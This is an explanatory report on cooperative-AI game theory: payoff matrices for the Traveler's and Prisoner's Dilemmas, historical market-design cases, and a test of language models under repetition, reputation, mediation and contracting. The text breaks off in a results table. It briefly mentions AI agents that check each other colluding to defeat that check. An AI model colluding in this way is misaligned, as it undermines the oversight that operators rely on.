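# How game-theoretic research on cooperation among AI agents reaches engineering and governance

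## What the theory offers and what counts as reaching practice

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others choose. Economists use it to analyse auctions and price competition, and political scientists use it to analyse arms races. Since about 2020, researchers in a small field called cooperative AI have applied it to AI agents, which are programs that act for a person or firm with little supervision, for instance by buying services, negotiating terms or dividing up work. They prove theorems about when such agents can cooperate even though the people or firms they act for want different things.

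It is less clear whether these theorems change anything outside the literature. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, set out one of the field's first research agendas. Much of the planned work was theoretical, and Clifton listed "whether and how such research translates into" governance as an open question.

### Games and equilibria

In game theory, a game consists of players, the strategies open to each, and payoffs. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one player, given that player's goals. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Players can be stuck in an equilibrium they all dislike, because leaving it would require them to change strategies together and each controls only its own.

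*Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) uses the Traveler's Dilemma to show how bad this can get. Two AI agents together provide a service. Each picks a quality level from 0 to 7 for its part, and the overall quality is the lower of the two levels. Humanity, which is not a player, wants the overall quality to be as high as possible. The agents want almost the same thing. Each agent's payoff is the overall quality plus a bonus of 4 points if it chose the lower level, 2 if the agents tie, and 0 if it chose the higher level.

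Suppose both start at 7. Each receives 7 + 2 = 9. If one agent drops to 6, overall quality falls to 6, but that agent now collects the full bonus and receives 6 + 4 = 10. The other agent is left with 6. It could match at 6 and receive 8, or go down to 5 and receive 9, so it goes down to 5. The same comparison repeats at every level:

| If the other agent chooses | Matching it pays | Going one level lower pays |
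|---|---|---|
| 7 | 9 | 10 |
| 6 | 8 | 9 |
| 5 | 7 | 8 |
| 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 0 | 2 | no lower level |

Undercutting always brings an agent one point more than matching, until both agents are at 0. The undercutting stops there because an agent that raised its quality alone would leave the service at 0 and lose its 2 points. The pair (0,0) is the game's only equilibrium. It gives humanity the worst possible service and each agent 2 points, when each could have had 9.

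This result does not require very sophisticated players. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that typical learning algorithms would also end at (0,0) if they tracked only their own agent's payoff.

The result does not depend on the number of levels, so it also holds when alignment is closer to perfect than a bonus of 4 on a scale of 7 allows. With levels from 0 to 1,000 and the same bonus, each agent's payoff stays within 0.4 per cent of the scale from what humanity wants, but undercutting by one level still gains one point and the service still ends at 0. The size of the bonus relative to one step does matter. With a bonus below 2, undercutting by one level would cost an agent more than it gained, and (7,7) would be stable. The example therefore does not prove that every small misalignment ends in disaster, but it does show a risk in services where an agent can reduce quality in steps that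 are small compared with its private gain.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma and repeated play

Most of the theory uses a simpler game, the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each of two agents either cooperates or defects. With Conitzer and Oesterheld's numbers, the payoffs are as follows (agent A's first):

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A scores one point more by defecting than by cooperating. Against a cooperator A gets 4 instead of 3, and against a defector 1 instead of 0. The same is true for B, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. A game like this, in which each player gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate than if all defect, is called a social dilemma. Clifton distinguishes two reasons to defect, "greed" (the gain from exploiting a cooperator) and "fear"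 (the loss from being the only cooperator), and also applies the term to games with only one of them.

The oldest way out is repetition. Suppose the same two agents meet round after round with no known last round, and each values a payoff one round ahead at a fraction δ of the same payoff now. This fraction, between 0 and 1, is the discount factor. Suppose also that both play a strategy with the name "grim trigger": cooperate as long as nobody has ever defected, and after any defection defect forever. An agent that keeps cooperating then receives

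3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

An agent that defects today receives 4 once and 1 in every later round:

4 + δ + δ² + … = 4 + δ/(1 − δ).

Cooperation is at least as good if 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 4 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 4 − 3δ, so δ ≥ 1/3. Above that threshold, neither agent gains by defecting in any round. The strategy's threat is also credible, because the best reply to an opponent that defects forever is to defect as well.

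The textbook chapter *Repeated Games* treats the discount factor δ as the probability that another round will follow, so the expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ). The threshold of 1/3 then corresponds to only 1.5 expected rounds. In the chapter's own example, the payoff for exploiting a cooperator is 5 rather than 4, which raises the threshold to 1/2, or two expected rounds. The players in that example are firms, and they "cooperate" by both bidding high, presumably at the buyer's expense. The algebra is the same for welcome cooperation and for collusion, meaning cooperation that harms third parties or defeats a check that relies on the agents' independence.

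Game theorists have generalised the argument in a family of results known as the "folk theorem". If the players are patient enough, almost any division of payoffs that the game allows can result from an equilibrium of the repeated game, provided each player gets more than the others could jointly hold it down to. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham teach a simple version in *A Folk Theorem for Discounted Repeated Games*. If every player strictly prefers some other outcome to a Nash equilibrium of the one-round game, the players can sustain that better outcome in every round when their discount factor is above some threshold below 1. The proof again uses grim trigger, in which the players keep to the better outcome until someone deviates and then play the one-round equilibrium forever. In the Traveler's Dilemma, a player who deviates from (7,7) gains 1 point once and then loses 7 points in every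 later round, so a discount factor of 1/8 is enough to keep the service at top quality.

Conitzer and Oesterheld do not regard this as a solution, partly because some interactions happen only once. The folk theorem also allows a vast number of equilibria, including permanent defection, and does not explain how players reach the same one (the problem of equilibrium selection). Cooperation of this kind can also be brittle. They cite work by Moon and Conitzer on players in a social network, where word of a defection spreads from neighbour to neighbour. In those experiments, a gradual change in the parameters led to a sudden shift from everyone being able to sustain cooperation to nobody being able to. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) point out in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* that if both agents know which round is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, hence none in the round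 before, and so on back to the start.

### Commitments and mechanisms

Agents that meet only once have no future cooperation to lose, so they need another reason to cooperate. A commitment, meaning a binding restriction on an agent's future behaviour that others can verify, can provide one. If agent A binds itself to cooperate no matter what, B defects and gets 4. If A binds itself to cooperate if and only if B does, B has to choose between 3 (both cooperate) and 1 (both defect), and cooperates. Dafoe and colleagues observe that such a conditional promise is enough to resolve the Prisoner's Dilemma, but is typically much harder to construct because the agent has to bind itself to a pattern of behaviour rather than a single act. They list reputation, delegation to a trusted third party, contracts and tamper-resistant hardware as possible commitment devices. Software agents may also be able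 to read each other's code and condition their behaviour on it, which people cannot do. The theory of program equilibrium describes this situation.

An agent that can make binding promises can also make binding threats. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and whoever swerves loses face. Clifton describes the danger of a race in which each driver tries to be the first to throw the steering wheel out of the window, because they crash if both throw out their wheels.

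Mechanism design means choosing the rules of an interaction so that self-interested players reach a desired outcome. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, both agents could agree to a contract under which anyone who defects pays the other agent 2 points. Exploiting a cooperator then yields 4 − 2 = 2, less than the 3 from mutual cooperation. Cooperating with a defector yields 0 + 2 = 2, more than the 1 from mutual defection. Cooperation is now the better choice whatever the other agent does, and any payment above 1 would have the same effect. The agents' goals do not change. The calculation assumes that someone can observe what each agent did and transfer the points, and the scheme doesn't work without this.

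The theory also identifies limits. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2007), which explains that year's economics prize for mechanism design, uses the sale of a piano as an example. Erika owns it, Peter may want it, and neither knows what it is worth to the other. They could both name a price at the same time and trade halfway between the two whenever Peter's is higher. But Erika gains by overstating her value and Peter by understating his. If each value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the best equilibrium of this auction produces a sale only if Peter's value exceeds Erika's by at least 1/4. If Erika values the piano at 0.5 and Peter at 0.6, no sale takes place, although both could gain from one. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no voluntary mechanism can capture all the gains in such a setting, and that none does better on average than this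 auction. The same limit applies to trading rules designed for AI agents, however capable the agents are.

In cooperative AI the usual term for such a rule or service is "cooperation mechanism". It makes cooperation stable without changing the agents' goals.

### Why ownership matters

Leaving agents' goals unchanged appeals only to someone who cannot change them. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish "vertical" coordination, between a human and a machine meant to serve them, from "horizontal" coordination, between several parties whose preferences all count. They treat horizontal problems, where bargaining, trust and commitment become difficult, as central to their field.

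The Traveler's Dilemma illustrates the difference. If one company operates both agents, it can abolish the bonus and pay each agent according to overall quality alone. Neither agent then gains by undercutting the other. The pair (0,0) technically remains an equilibrium, since neither agent can improve the service alone, but the company can instruct both to choose 7 without needing contracts or grim triggers. If two companies operate one agent each, neither can remove the bonus from the other's system. In Conitzer and Oesterheld's reading of the game, each agent may be perfectly aligned with its own group of people, while the interests of the two groups differ slightly. The service can then end at 0 even if each developer has solved its own alignment problem.

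*A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde's 2026 research agenda from Carnegie Mellon University, makes the same case for platforms where agents from different providers meet. Developers can help by instructing or training their models to be considerate, but the operator of an open platform cannot assume that every participant has done so, or that the instruction will hold under strong pressure to earn more. The operator does control the platform's rules.

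Such platforms still seem uncommon. In June 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* described most present-day cases as teams of agents under a single actor, with more complex ecosystems of several owners only beginning to emerge. This should temper expectations, especially since the foundation has good reason to stress the opposite. A firm that runs its own team of agents mostly faces an engineering problem of communication and division of labour. Game theory still has some use there, for example when one agent is supposed to check another and the operator wants to be sure that the two do not collude. But demand for the theory should be strongest in marketplaces, payment systems and other places where strangers' agents meet, and many of these are still being built.

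### Who does the research and who pays

The field is small, and much of its money has come from one donor. The two agendas of 2020 set its outline. Clifton wrote one for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, and focused on catastrophic conflict between powerful AI systems. Dafoe and colleagues at the University of Oxford, the University of Waterloo and the AI company DeepMind wrote the other, which covered far more, including tools that help people cooperate with each other.

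A dedicated funder, the Cooperative AI Foundation, followed in 2021. The charity has a $15 million endowment committed by the philanthropic organisation Macroscopic Ventures. The foundation's *Chief Executive Officer* (2026), a job advertisement, gives the founding date and acknowledges that advanced agents are arriving much sooner than expected and that the foundation's priorities may have to change. The foundation's *Announcements* list its first major grant as $500,000 for the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab at Carnegie Mellon. The lab, led by Vincent Conitzer, aims to develop a game theory suited to advanced, autonomous AI agents. Another $3 million for the lab was to come from the Center on Emerging Risk Research, which the EA Forum's *Cooperative AI Foundation* identifies as an earlier name of Macroscopic Ventures, so both sums originate with the same donor.

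The people involved are similarly closely connected. The Cooperative AI Foundation lists Dafoe and Clifton among its trustees, along with the chief scientific officer of Microsoft and a second researcher from Google DeepMind. Its advisers include Conitzer and a researcher from OpenAI. The foundation explicitly aims to win more attention for the subject in AI companies and governments (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2024). Google DeepMind and the British research agency ARIA are partners in its 2026 funding call, which is worth up to $10 million.

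This gives ideas a short path from academic research to people inside the companies. It also makes influence harder to judge, because the people best placed to report that the research matters are often those who wrote or funded it.

### Five stages from proof to practice

Some yardstick is therefore necessary. The one below is a working scale and comes from none of the works named above.

1. Proof: a researcher has derived a result from stated assumptions, such as the threshold of 1/3 for grim trigger.
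2. Prototype: someone has built software that carries out the idea, if only in a toy setting.
3. Test on current models: researchers have tried the idea on the language models that companies now offer, and have measured the outcome.
4. Mention in an adopter's document: a company, standards body or public authority that could put the idea to use refers to it in a text of its own.
5. Use in a deployed system or a binding rule: the idea operates where real users depend on it, or a regulator can enforce it.

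A typical theorem in this field establishes that a cooperative equilibrium exists. Tewolde stresses that it remains open whether a language model will recognise that equilibrium, select it and carry it out correctly. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, two agents that defect in every round are also in equilibrium, so a model that settles on defection is still consistent with the theorem.

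A result reaches an adopter's document only when an organization that could use it, such as a regulator or company, draws on it in its own text. A researcher's statement that a result will be useful to regulators is a claim of influence, not evidence of it. Grants and board seats do not qualify either. Google DeepMind's part in a funding call shows that the company is interested in the question, but does not show whether it uses any of the answers. Even a genuine mention is weaker evidence than deployment, since companies and authorities publish many documents that bind nobody.

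At the final stage, the hardest thing to judge is whether a practice that resembles the theory came from it. Dafoe and colleagues point to eBay and Amazon, whose users already rely on reputation systems. Ratings make a seller's conduct today affect its later sales, a design that the theory of repeated games supports. But many shopkeepers arrived at the same idea without a theorem. Crediting the research requires a record from the adopter that connects the design to it, or at least a chain of people and documents linking the two. An idea may also skip stages. A company can deploy a rule that nobody has tested on current models, and its use alone is then no evidence that the rule works in practice as it does in the proof.

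## Earlier cases in which game theory changed real systems

Economists and computer scientists applied game theory to real systems several times before the field of cooperative AI existed. Four cases are well documented: the US radio spectrum auctions, kidney exchange, patrol schedules at Los Angeles airport, and the fee reform of the Ethereum blockchain. All four reached the last of the five stages, a deployed system or a binding rule, but theory's role varied considerably.

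### The US spectrum auctions

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses the use of radio frequencies in the United States. It used to choose between applicants in hearings, which could take years. Congress replaced the hearings with lotteries in 1982, and nearly 400,000 applications for cellular licences followed, as McAfee, McMillan and Wilkie recount in *The Greatest Auction in History*. In August 1993 Congress told the FCC to switch to auctions, starting within a year. The FCC hired McMillan as an adviser, and the telephone companies that wanted to bid hired their own economists, including McAfee.

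Nobody knew what a licence for a new kind of service would earn. In a sealed-bid auction, the winner tends to be whoever overestimated the value most (the "winner's curse"), so sensible bidders offer well below their own estimates. If they can watch each other's bids over several rounds, they learn what others think the licence is worth and can bid higher with less risk of overpaying. Paul Milgrom and Robert Weber showed in 1982 that open ascending auctions raise more revenue on average for this reason, provided the bidders are alike at the outset.

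Their result concerned a single item, but the FCC had thousands of licences whose values depended on each other. McAfee and colleagues describe a bidder who values two items at $1 each but $3 as a pair. If the items go on sale one after the other, the bidder might pay $2 for the first in the hope of getting the second for $1. Once it owns the first, it would pay up to $2 for the second, so it can end up paying $4 for a pair worth $3.

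Milgrom and Robert Wilson, working for Pacific Bell, and McAfee, working for another telephone company, proposed selling many licences at the same time, over many rounds, and closing none until bidding had stopped on all of them. A bidder could then switch to other licences as prices changed. But every bidder would prefer to wait and see what the others did, and if they all waited there would be no bids. Milgrom and Wilson added an "activity rule" to prevent this. Under a 50 per cent rule, for example, a bidder that hopes to win twelve licences must hold the highest bid or make a new one on at least six in every round, or it loses the right to bid on twelve later.

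The FCC adopted the simultaneous auction design in March 1994. Its order, *In the Matter of Implementation of Section 309(j) of the Communications Act* (1994), cites papers by Milgrom, Wilson and McAfee at length and uses auction theory to justify open bidding. The order is the adopter's own record of where the design came from, and few claims about game theory's influence have evidence as good.

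The FCC did not adopt a proposal from some of the economists to let bidders make all-or-nothing bids for packages of licences. Experiments at Caltech supported the idea, but the FCC doubted that results with 10 bidders and 54 licences would carry over to hundreds of each. Even 30 licences, five in each of six areas, can be combined into more than a billion packages. Package bids also create a free-rider problem. Suppose two regional firms value their own regions at 6 each, while a national firm values the two together at 10. The regional firms should win because their combined value is 12, but each hopes that the other will raise its bid, so the national firm may win instead.

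The FCC also resisted large bid increments. Milgrom had argued that they do little harm. An increment of 10 per cent causes a wrong result only if the two highest values are within about 10 per cent of each other, and the loss is then at most 10 per cent, so the expected loss is on the order of 1 per cent. According to McAfee and colleagues, this argument convinced most of the economists but not the commission or the companies.

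In the first auction, in July 1994, ten licences sold for $617 million after 47 rounds, according to the FCC's *Completed Spectrum Auctions*. McAfee and colleagues put worldwide sales under the design at more than $100 billion. They also point to a later auction in which similar licences sold for similar prices and several bidders assembled national coverage. Those results are better evidence than revenue that the design worked as intended, although the people reporting them helped create the design.

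Revenue can be a misleading measure of an auction's success. The FCC's list shows winning bids of $10.07 billion for the "C block" auction of 1995–96, the largest total of the first six auctions. But the commission had let these bidders pay in instalments, and all the major ones defaulted and declared bankruptcy, as Roth (2002) notes in *The Economist as Engineer*. Bidders in the early auctions also used the last three digits of their bids to name licences and so threaten rivals. To stop this, the FCC restricted bids to preset amounts in 1997. Neither problem had much to do with the theorems that guided the choice of auction.

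### The Dutch auction of 2000

An auction design that works in one country can fail in another for reasons that standard models leave out. These models usually take the number of bidders as given, but companies first decide whether bidding is worthwhile.

*How (Not) to Run Auctions* (Klemperer, 2001) compares Europe's sales of third-generation mobile phone licences. Klemperer was the main auction theorist advising the British government, which at first planned to sell four licences. Britain already had four established operators, and new companies might have stayed away from an ascending auction because an established operator could always outbid them. The advisers therefore prepared a hybrid auction with a final round of sealed bids to give weaker bidders a chance. When it became possible to sell five licences, at least one had to go to a newcomer, so the government switched to a simple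 ascending auction. Nine newcomers took part, and the sale raised 39 billion euros.

The Netherlands copied the ascending auction a few months later, but offered five licences in a market with five established operators. The strongest potential newcomers formed partnerships with those operators instead of bidding against them. Versatel, a weak newcomer, entered but stopped bidding after an operator threatened to sue it for damages if it continued. The auction raised less than 3 billion euros, compared with the almost 10 billion the government had forecast.

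Klemperer had predicted the lack of newcomers, and the Dutch press had quoted him, which makes his explanation more convincing than one produced after the auction. Competition policy also contributed, by permitting the partnerships, and high revenue was not an official goal of the sale. Still, the Dutch government had copied rules that suited an earlier, successful auction because it had a spare licence, which the Dutch auction lacked.

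### Roth's argument for engineering

In *The Economist as Engineer*, Alvin Roth compares market design to building bridges. A simple model with gravity and perfectly rigid beams explains why a suspension bridge stands up, but a builder also has to deal with wind, soil and metal. Engineers often cannot solve these complications by analysis, so they use physical models and computation. Roth argues that market designers likewise need laboratory experiments and computer simulation, and should publish what they learn about details so that the knowledge accumulates.

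His main example is his 1990s redesign of the clearinghouse that assigns American doctors to their first hospital jobs. The goal is a "stable" assignment, in which no doctor and hospital would both prefer each other to their assigned partners. Theorists had proved that a stable assignment always exists in simple markets, but it may not exist when some doctors are couples who want two jobs in the same city.

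None of the theorems in Roth's own textbook applied directly to this market. Only the counterexamples did, and they did not show how often problems would arise. Computations with the market's data showed that problems were rare in large markets. The clearinghouse adopted the new algorithm in 1997, and by 2002 it was placing more than 20,000 doctors a year.

Researchers ran small laboratory auctions to see whether package bidding could work at all, because nobody had data on it at the scale of the spectrum auctions. In one experiment, the simultaneous auction became less efficient as the licences became more valuable in combination. An auction with package bids lost little efficiency, but it took many more rounds. In 2000 the FCC drew up compromise rules that allowed each bidder at most twelve packages, though nobody had proved that this was the best design.

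### Kidney exchange

Many people who need a kidney have a relative who is willing to donate but whose kidney their body would reject. Two such patients can swap donors if each donor's kidney suits the other patient. In 2003 about 60,000 Americans were waiting for a kidney from a deceased donor and 3,436 died while waiting, according to Roth, Sönmez and Ünver in *A Kidney Exchange Clearinghouse in New England*.

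Hospitals had already carried out a few kidney swaps. *Kidney Exchange*, by Roth, Sönmez and Ünver, explored how to organise them on a larger scale. It built on David Gale's "top trading cycles" algorithm. Each patient points to the donor whose kidney suits them best, and each donor points to the patient they came with. Following these arrows eventually leads round in a circle. The patients in that circle get the kidneys they pointed to and leave with their donors, and the rest repeat the procedure. Roth had proved in 1982 that nobody can gain by misstating their preferences under such a rule. A patient cannot obtain a kidney from an earlier circle by lying, because everyone in that circle got the kidney they wanted most without needing this patient's donor.

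*Pairwise Kidney Exchange* describes two changes that surgeons in New England asked for. They wanted to begin with exchanges between only two pairs, and they regarded all compatible kidneys from healthy donors as equally good. No contract can force a donor to give up a kidney, and a donor might withdraw once their own relative had received one, so hospitals performed all the operations in an exchange at the same time. Limiting exchanges to two pairs meant four simultaneous operations instead of the six needed for three pairs.

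With these changes, the problem became finding the largest possible number of separate swaps. The changes also ruled out some transplants. If donor A can give only to patient B, donor B only to patient C, and donor C only to patient A, a three-way exchange would help all three patients, but no two-way exchange is possible.

In September 2004 a regional transplant committee approved the clearinghouse, which the three economists had proposed with the surgeon Francis Delmonico and his colleague Susan Saidman. Growth was slow. When a national pilot began, Roth told American Medical News (2011) that it was still working "on a very small scale" and that getting hospitals to take part would be hard. Later programmes added three-way exchanges and long chains that start with a donor who has no patient of their own. By the early 2020s kidney exchange had become a standard treatment, with about a thousand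 US transplants a year.

The second change may have prevented more transplants than anyone expected. In the original model, a patient whose own donor was compatible could still join in the hope of a better kidney, such as one from a younger donor. Once the model treated all compatible kidneys as equal, these pairs had no reason to take part. Their donors are valuable to an exchange because many have blood type O, which suits patients of every blood type. In *Minimalist Market Design* (2024), Sönmez cites an estimate that including compatible pairs could increase the number of transplants by as much as 160 per cent. He co-wrote both the original model and the estimate, so he is not a neutral judge. Other programmes in the country followed the New England programme's design and also left out compatible pairs.

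### Patrols at Los Angeles airport

Computer scientists applied the theory of commitment to police patrols. An attacker can watch an airport for weeks before acting, so the police in effect commit to a patrol pattern and the attacker responds to it. The best pattern is usually random, but some random patterns are better than others.

A small game shows what a player can gain from committing to a random choice. The leader's payoffs come first:

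| | Follower plays left | Follower plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays top | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader plays bottom | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

Without commitment, the leader plays top, which gives it a higher payoff whatever the follower does. The follower therefore plays left, and the leader gets 2. If the leader commits to bottom, the follower plays right and the leader gets 3. The leader can also commit to playing top with probability p. The follower's expected payoff is then p from left and 2(1 − p) from right, so right is at least as good for the follower when p ≤ 2/3. If the follower plays right, the leader's expected payoff is 4p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + p, which reaches 3⅔ at p = 2/3.

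Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm showed how to compute such commitments efficiently in *Computing the Optimal Strategy to Commit to* (2006). For each action the follower could take, their method finds the leader's best randomized strategy among those that make that action a best reply. It then picks whichever of these strategies is best for the leader. They also proved that the problem is computationally hard in general when the leader does not know which of several types of follower it faces.

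Airport police are in that position. Milind Tambe's group at the University of Southern California developed a faster algorithm for this harder problem and built a scheduler, ARMOR, around it. Los Angeles airport began using it in August 2007 to place vehicle checkpoints on the approach roads and assign dog patrols to terminals. Officers supplied estimates of the damage an attack on each target would do. They could also require or forbid a checkpoint at a given time, and overrule the schedule.

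ARMOR's developers showed in simulations that its schedules did better than simpler random ones against the attackers in their model. Attacks on airports are so rare that nobody could measure whether ARMOR prevented any. Its deployment and the later use of related systems by the US air marshals and Coast Guard are good evidence that security agencies found the method useful, but the evidence that it made anyone safer is much weaker.

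### Ethereum's fee reform

Ethereum is a public ledger that thousands of computers maintain together. Users pay a fee to have a transaction included in the next "block" of entries. Until 2021 they had to guess how much to offer, because each paid the full amount they bid and the highest bids went first.

Vitalik Buterin and several other developers proposed a different system, EIP-1559, in April 2019. Under it the software sets a base fee that everyone must pay. If a block is fuller than a target size, the base fee for the next block rises, and if it is emptier the fee falls:

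new base fee = old base fee × (1 + ⅛ × (size − target) / target).

The largest block allowed is twice the target, so the base fee can rise by at most 12.5 per cent per block. Five full blocks in a row raise it by about 80 per cent. The network destroys the base fee, and users can add a tip for the operator who assembles the block.

Tim Roughgarden, a computer scientist at Columbia University, published the main theoretical analysis of the design in December 2020, more than a year and a half after it was proposed. Economics had already had some influence on the design, since Buterin had drawn on research about whether to set prices or quantities.

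Roughgarden explained in his report why the network has to destroy the base fee. If the operator received it, operator and user could agree on a private refund, and the official fee would have no effect. He also found that users could normally just offer the base fee and a small tip, without guessing what others were bidding. When demand jumps suddenly, however, the base fee is still too low and users compete through tips again. He discussed alternatives, including a version without tips, but the developers kept their own design, which took effect in August 2021.

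Roughgarden had warned that no fee system was likely to make transactions much cheaper on average. In 2022, Yulin Liu and colleagues found from the network's data that the level of fees had indeed changed little, although fees had become easier to estimate and waiting times had fallen. The theory gave people a reason to trust the design and a realistic idea of what it would achieve.

### What the successes had in common

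Somebody could change the rules in each of these cases, and most of them had identifiable participants and results that could be counted:

| Case | Who could change the rules | Participants | What researchers could measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrum auctions | The FCC, under an act of Congress | Registered companies | Prices, who won which licences |
| Kidney exchange | A regional transplant committee | Patients and donors known to hospitals | Transplants |
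| Airport patrols | The airport police | Known officers, unknown attackers | Simulated losses only |
| Ethereum fees | Developers, if the network's operators installed the update | Anyone, under a pseudonym | Fees and waiting times |

Researchers also tended to stay involved after the first version of a system. Milgrom wrote the proposal behind the FCC's package bidding rules six years after the first auction, and the economists working on kidney exchange spent years collaborating with surgeons.

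Famous successes are a biased sample because designs that nobody adopted rarely leave a record, so we cannot tell how many had the same advantages and failed anyway. The Dutch auction had a government in charge, well-known bidders, a result that anyone could measure in euros and an expert warning in the newspapers, but it still failed, so these conditions are not enough. Divided authority does seem to cause harm. In California's electricity market, economists helped to design some parts while regulators kept control of others. Wholesale prices rose far above the regulated prices that utilities could charge their customers, which, according to Roth, brought the utilities to the verge of bankruptcy.

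AI agents that meet on an open network have no common rule-setter, although the operator of a single platform can set rules for that platform. They are also harder to identify than bidders in an FCC auction, where the agency knows whom to bill. In the FCC's June 2026 auction, which raised about $3.57 billion, a winner that failed to pay owed at least 20 per cent of the applicable bid, according to the FCC's *Auction of Advanced Wireless Services (AWS-3) Licenses Closes* (2026). An anonymous agent can break an agreement, disappear and return under a new name. Ethereum avoids this problem because its software automatically collects the fee as part of the transaction. This method works less well for a promise to do good work, because someone has to judge the work.

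Measurement looks more promising. A platform can log prices, completed deals and broken agreements, though harm to outsiders may not appear in its logs. Researchers can also test the agents themselves in thousands of trial markets, whereas auction designers had to recruit people for their experiments. Researchers would need to repeat these tests whenever developers released new models, so their continued involvement may matter even more than it did for the FCC.

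New platforms can also adopt novel designs more easily than established ones. McAfee and colleagues believe the FCC was able to do so partly because it had never held an auction and had no existing method to defend. They contrast it with the Department of the Interior, which kept selling offshore oil rights by sealed bids that they considered flawed. Many marketplaces for AI agents are in the same position as the FCC in 1993, and their operators will find the rules easier to change before companies have built businesses around them.

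## Interaction rules for agent platforms: proof, experiment and adoption

Operators of new agent marketplaces can still choose their rules freely, and research on cooperative AI offers them a short list of cooperation mechanisms. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem about four of them (repetition, reputation, mediation and contracting) and then compares them on language models. Companies have meanwhile published protocols, which are shared technical rules for how agents exchange messages, use tools and pay. These contain a good deal about identity and authorisation, but very little that would make two agents with different goals cooperate.

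### How the four mechanisms work

Grim trigger is a strategy for repeated games, in which the same agents play many rounds. The threat of losing a partner's cooperation deters defection if another round is likely enough.

Reputation works between strangers. Each agent meets a new partner in every round and sees a record of what that partner did before, so future partners can punish an agent for how it treated others. But punishment looks like cheating. Suppose agent B exploited agent A, and agent C meets B next. C should defect to punish B. But if C's next partner sees only that C defected, it may punish C. C is then better off cooperating with B, so B is unlikely to be punished for exploiting A.

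The "standing" rule solves this problem. Every agent starts as "good" and becomes "bad" only if it defects against a good partner. Defecting against a bad partner leaves the agent's label unchanged. To work out a partner's label, an agent has to know the partner's past, the past of the partner's own partners, and so on. Tewolde and colleagues therefore distinguish "Reputation−", which shows only the partner's own earlier rounds, from "Reputation+", which adds the longer history.

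A mediator is a third party that offers to choose actions for any agent that asks it to. Its plan is public. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a suitable plan is to cooperate for both agents if both delegate, and to defect on behalf of an agent that delegates alone. An agent's payoffs are then:

| | Other agent delegates | Other agent cooperates on its own | Other agent defects on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
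| Delegate | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Cooperate | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 1 | 4 | 1 |

An agent that delegates never does worse than it would by acting alone, and it does better if the other agent delegates too. Drivers do something similar when they let a navigation service choose their route based on other drivers' routes.

Contracting changes the payoffs, as in the earlier example where a defector must give the other agent 2 points. Cooperation then becomes the dominant choice, and if both agents cooperate, neither gives up any points. The contract applies only if both accept it, and each has a reason to accept because it can expect 3 points with the contract and 1 without. Joint acceptance matters because payments that each player promises on its own do not produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, according to a proof by Jackson and Wilkie (2005) that Tewolde and colleagues cite.

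### The theorem and its conditions

The theorem covers games in which all players act once, at the same time. It applies when such a game has a Nash equilibrium but another combination of actions would give every player strictly more. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the equilibrium is mutual defection and the better combination is mutual cooperation. Adding one of the mechanisms creates a larger game that has an equilibrium with the higher payoffs. This equilibrium is "subgame perfect", meaning that each player's strategy is a best reply after every possible course of play, so no player relies on a threat that it would be worse off carrying out. Repetition and Reputation+ also require a sufficiently high probability of another round, while mediation and contracting need no further condition.

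The proofs all use some version of grim trigger. With mediation and contracting, the players also fall back on the original equilibrium if they choose the wrong mediator or contract.

The guarantee is weaker for Reputation−. It has a Nash equilibrium with the higher payoffs, but players may not want to carry out the punishment when it is required. The same applies to repetition and to both forms of reputation if agents see only a limited number of past rounds, as they did in the experiment.

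Bad equilibria also remain possible. If every agent always defects and rejects every contract, no agent can gain by changing only its own behaviour. The theorem assumes that the mediator follows its plan, the records are accurate and payments go through.

Some familiar devices do not meet this standard at all. Defection remains the better choice in a Prisoner's Dilemma even if the players have non-binding talks beforehand, a third party makes a recommendation that nobody has to follow, or one player commits to a fixed strategy that ignores what the other does.

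### What language models did with the mechanisms

Tewolde and colleagues tested six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash in two versions, with and without step-by-step reasoning. The models made more than 50,000 decisions, playing each other in every possible combination.

They played four social dilemmas. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, exploiting a cooperator earned 3 points and mutual cooperation earned 2. In a public goods game, three players decided whether to contribute to a pot that grew by half and was then split equally, so a player got back only half of each point they contributed. The other two games were a small Traveler's Dilemma and a trust game in which an investor could hand over more money and a trustee could share the returns or keep them.

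The prompts told each model to maximise its own points. They did not name the games, to discourage models from reciting textbook answers. With repetition or reputation, another round followed with probability 0.8, well above the 1/2 needed for grim trigger to sustain cooperation in this version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. For mediation and contracting, each agent proposed a design, and the agents then voted on which one to use.

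The table below uses a scale on which 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The columns for single games apply this scale to the average payoffs the paper reports for each game.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust game | Mean | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 | 0.021 |
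| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Reputation− | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 | not computed |
| Reputation+ | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 | not computed |
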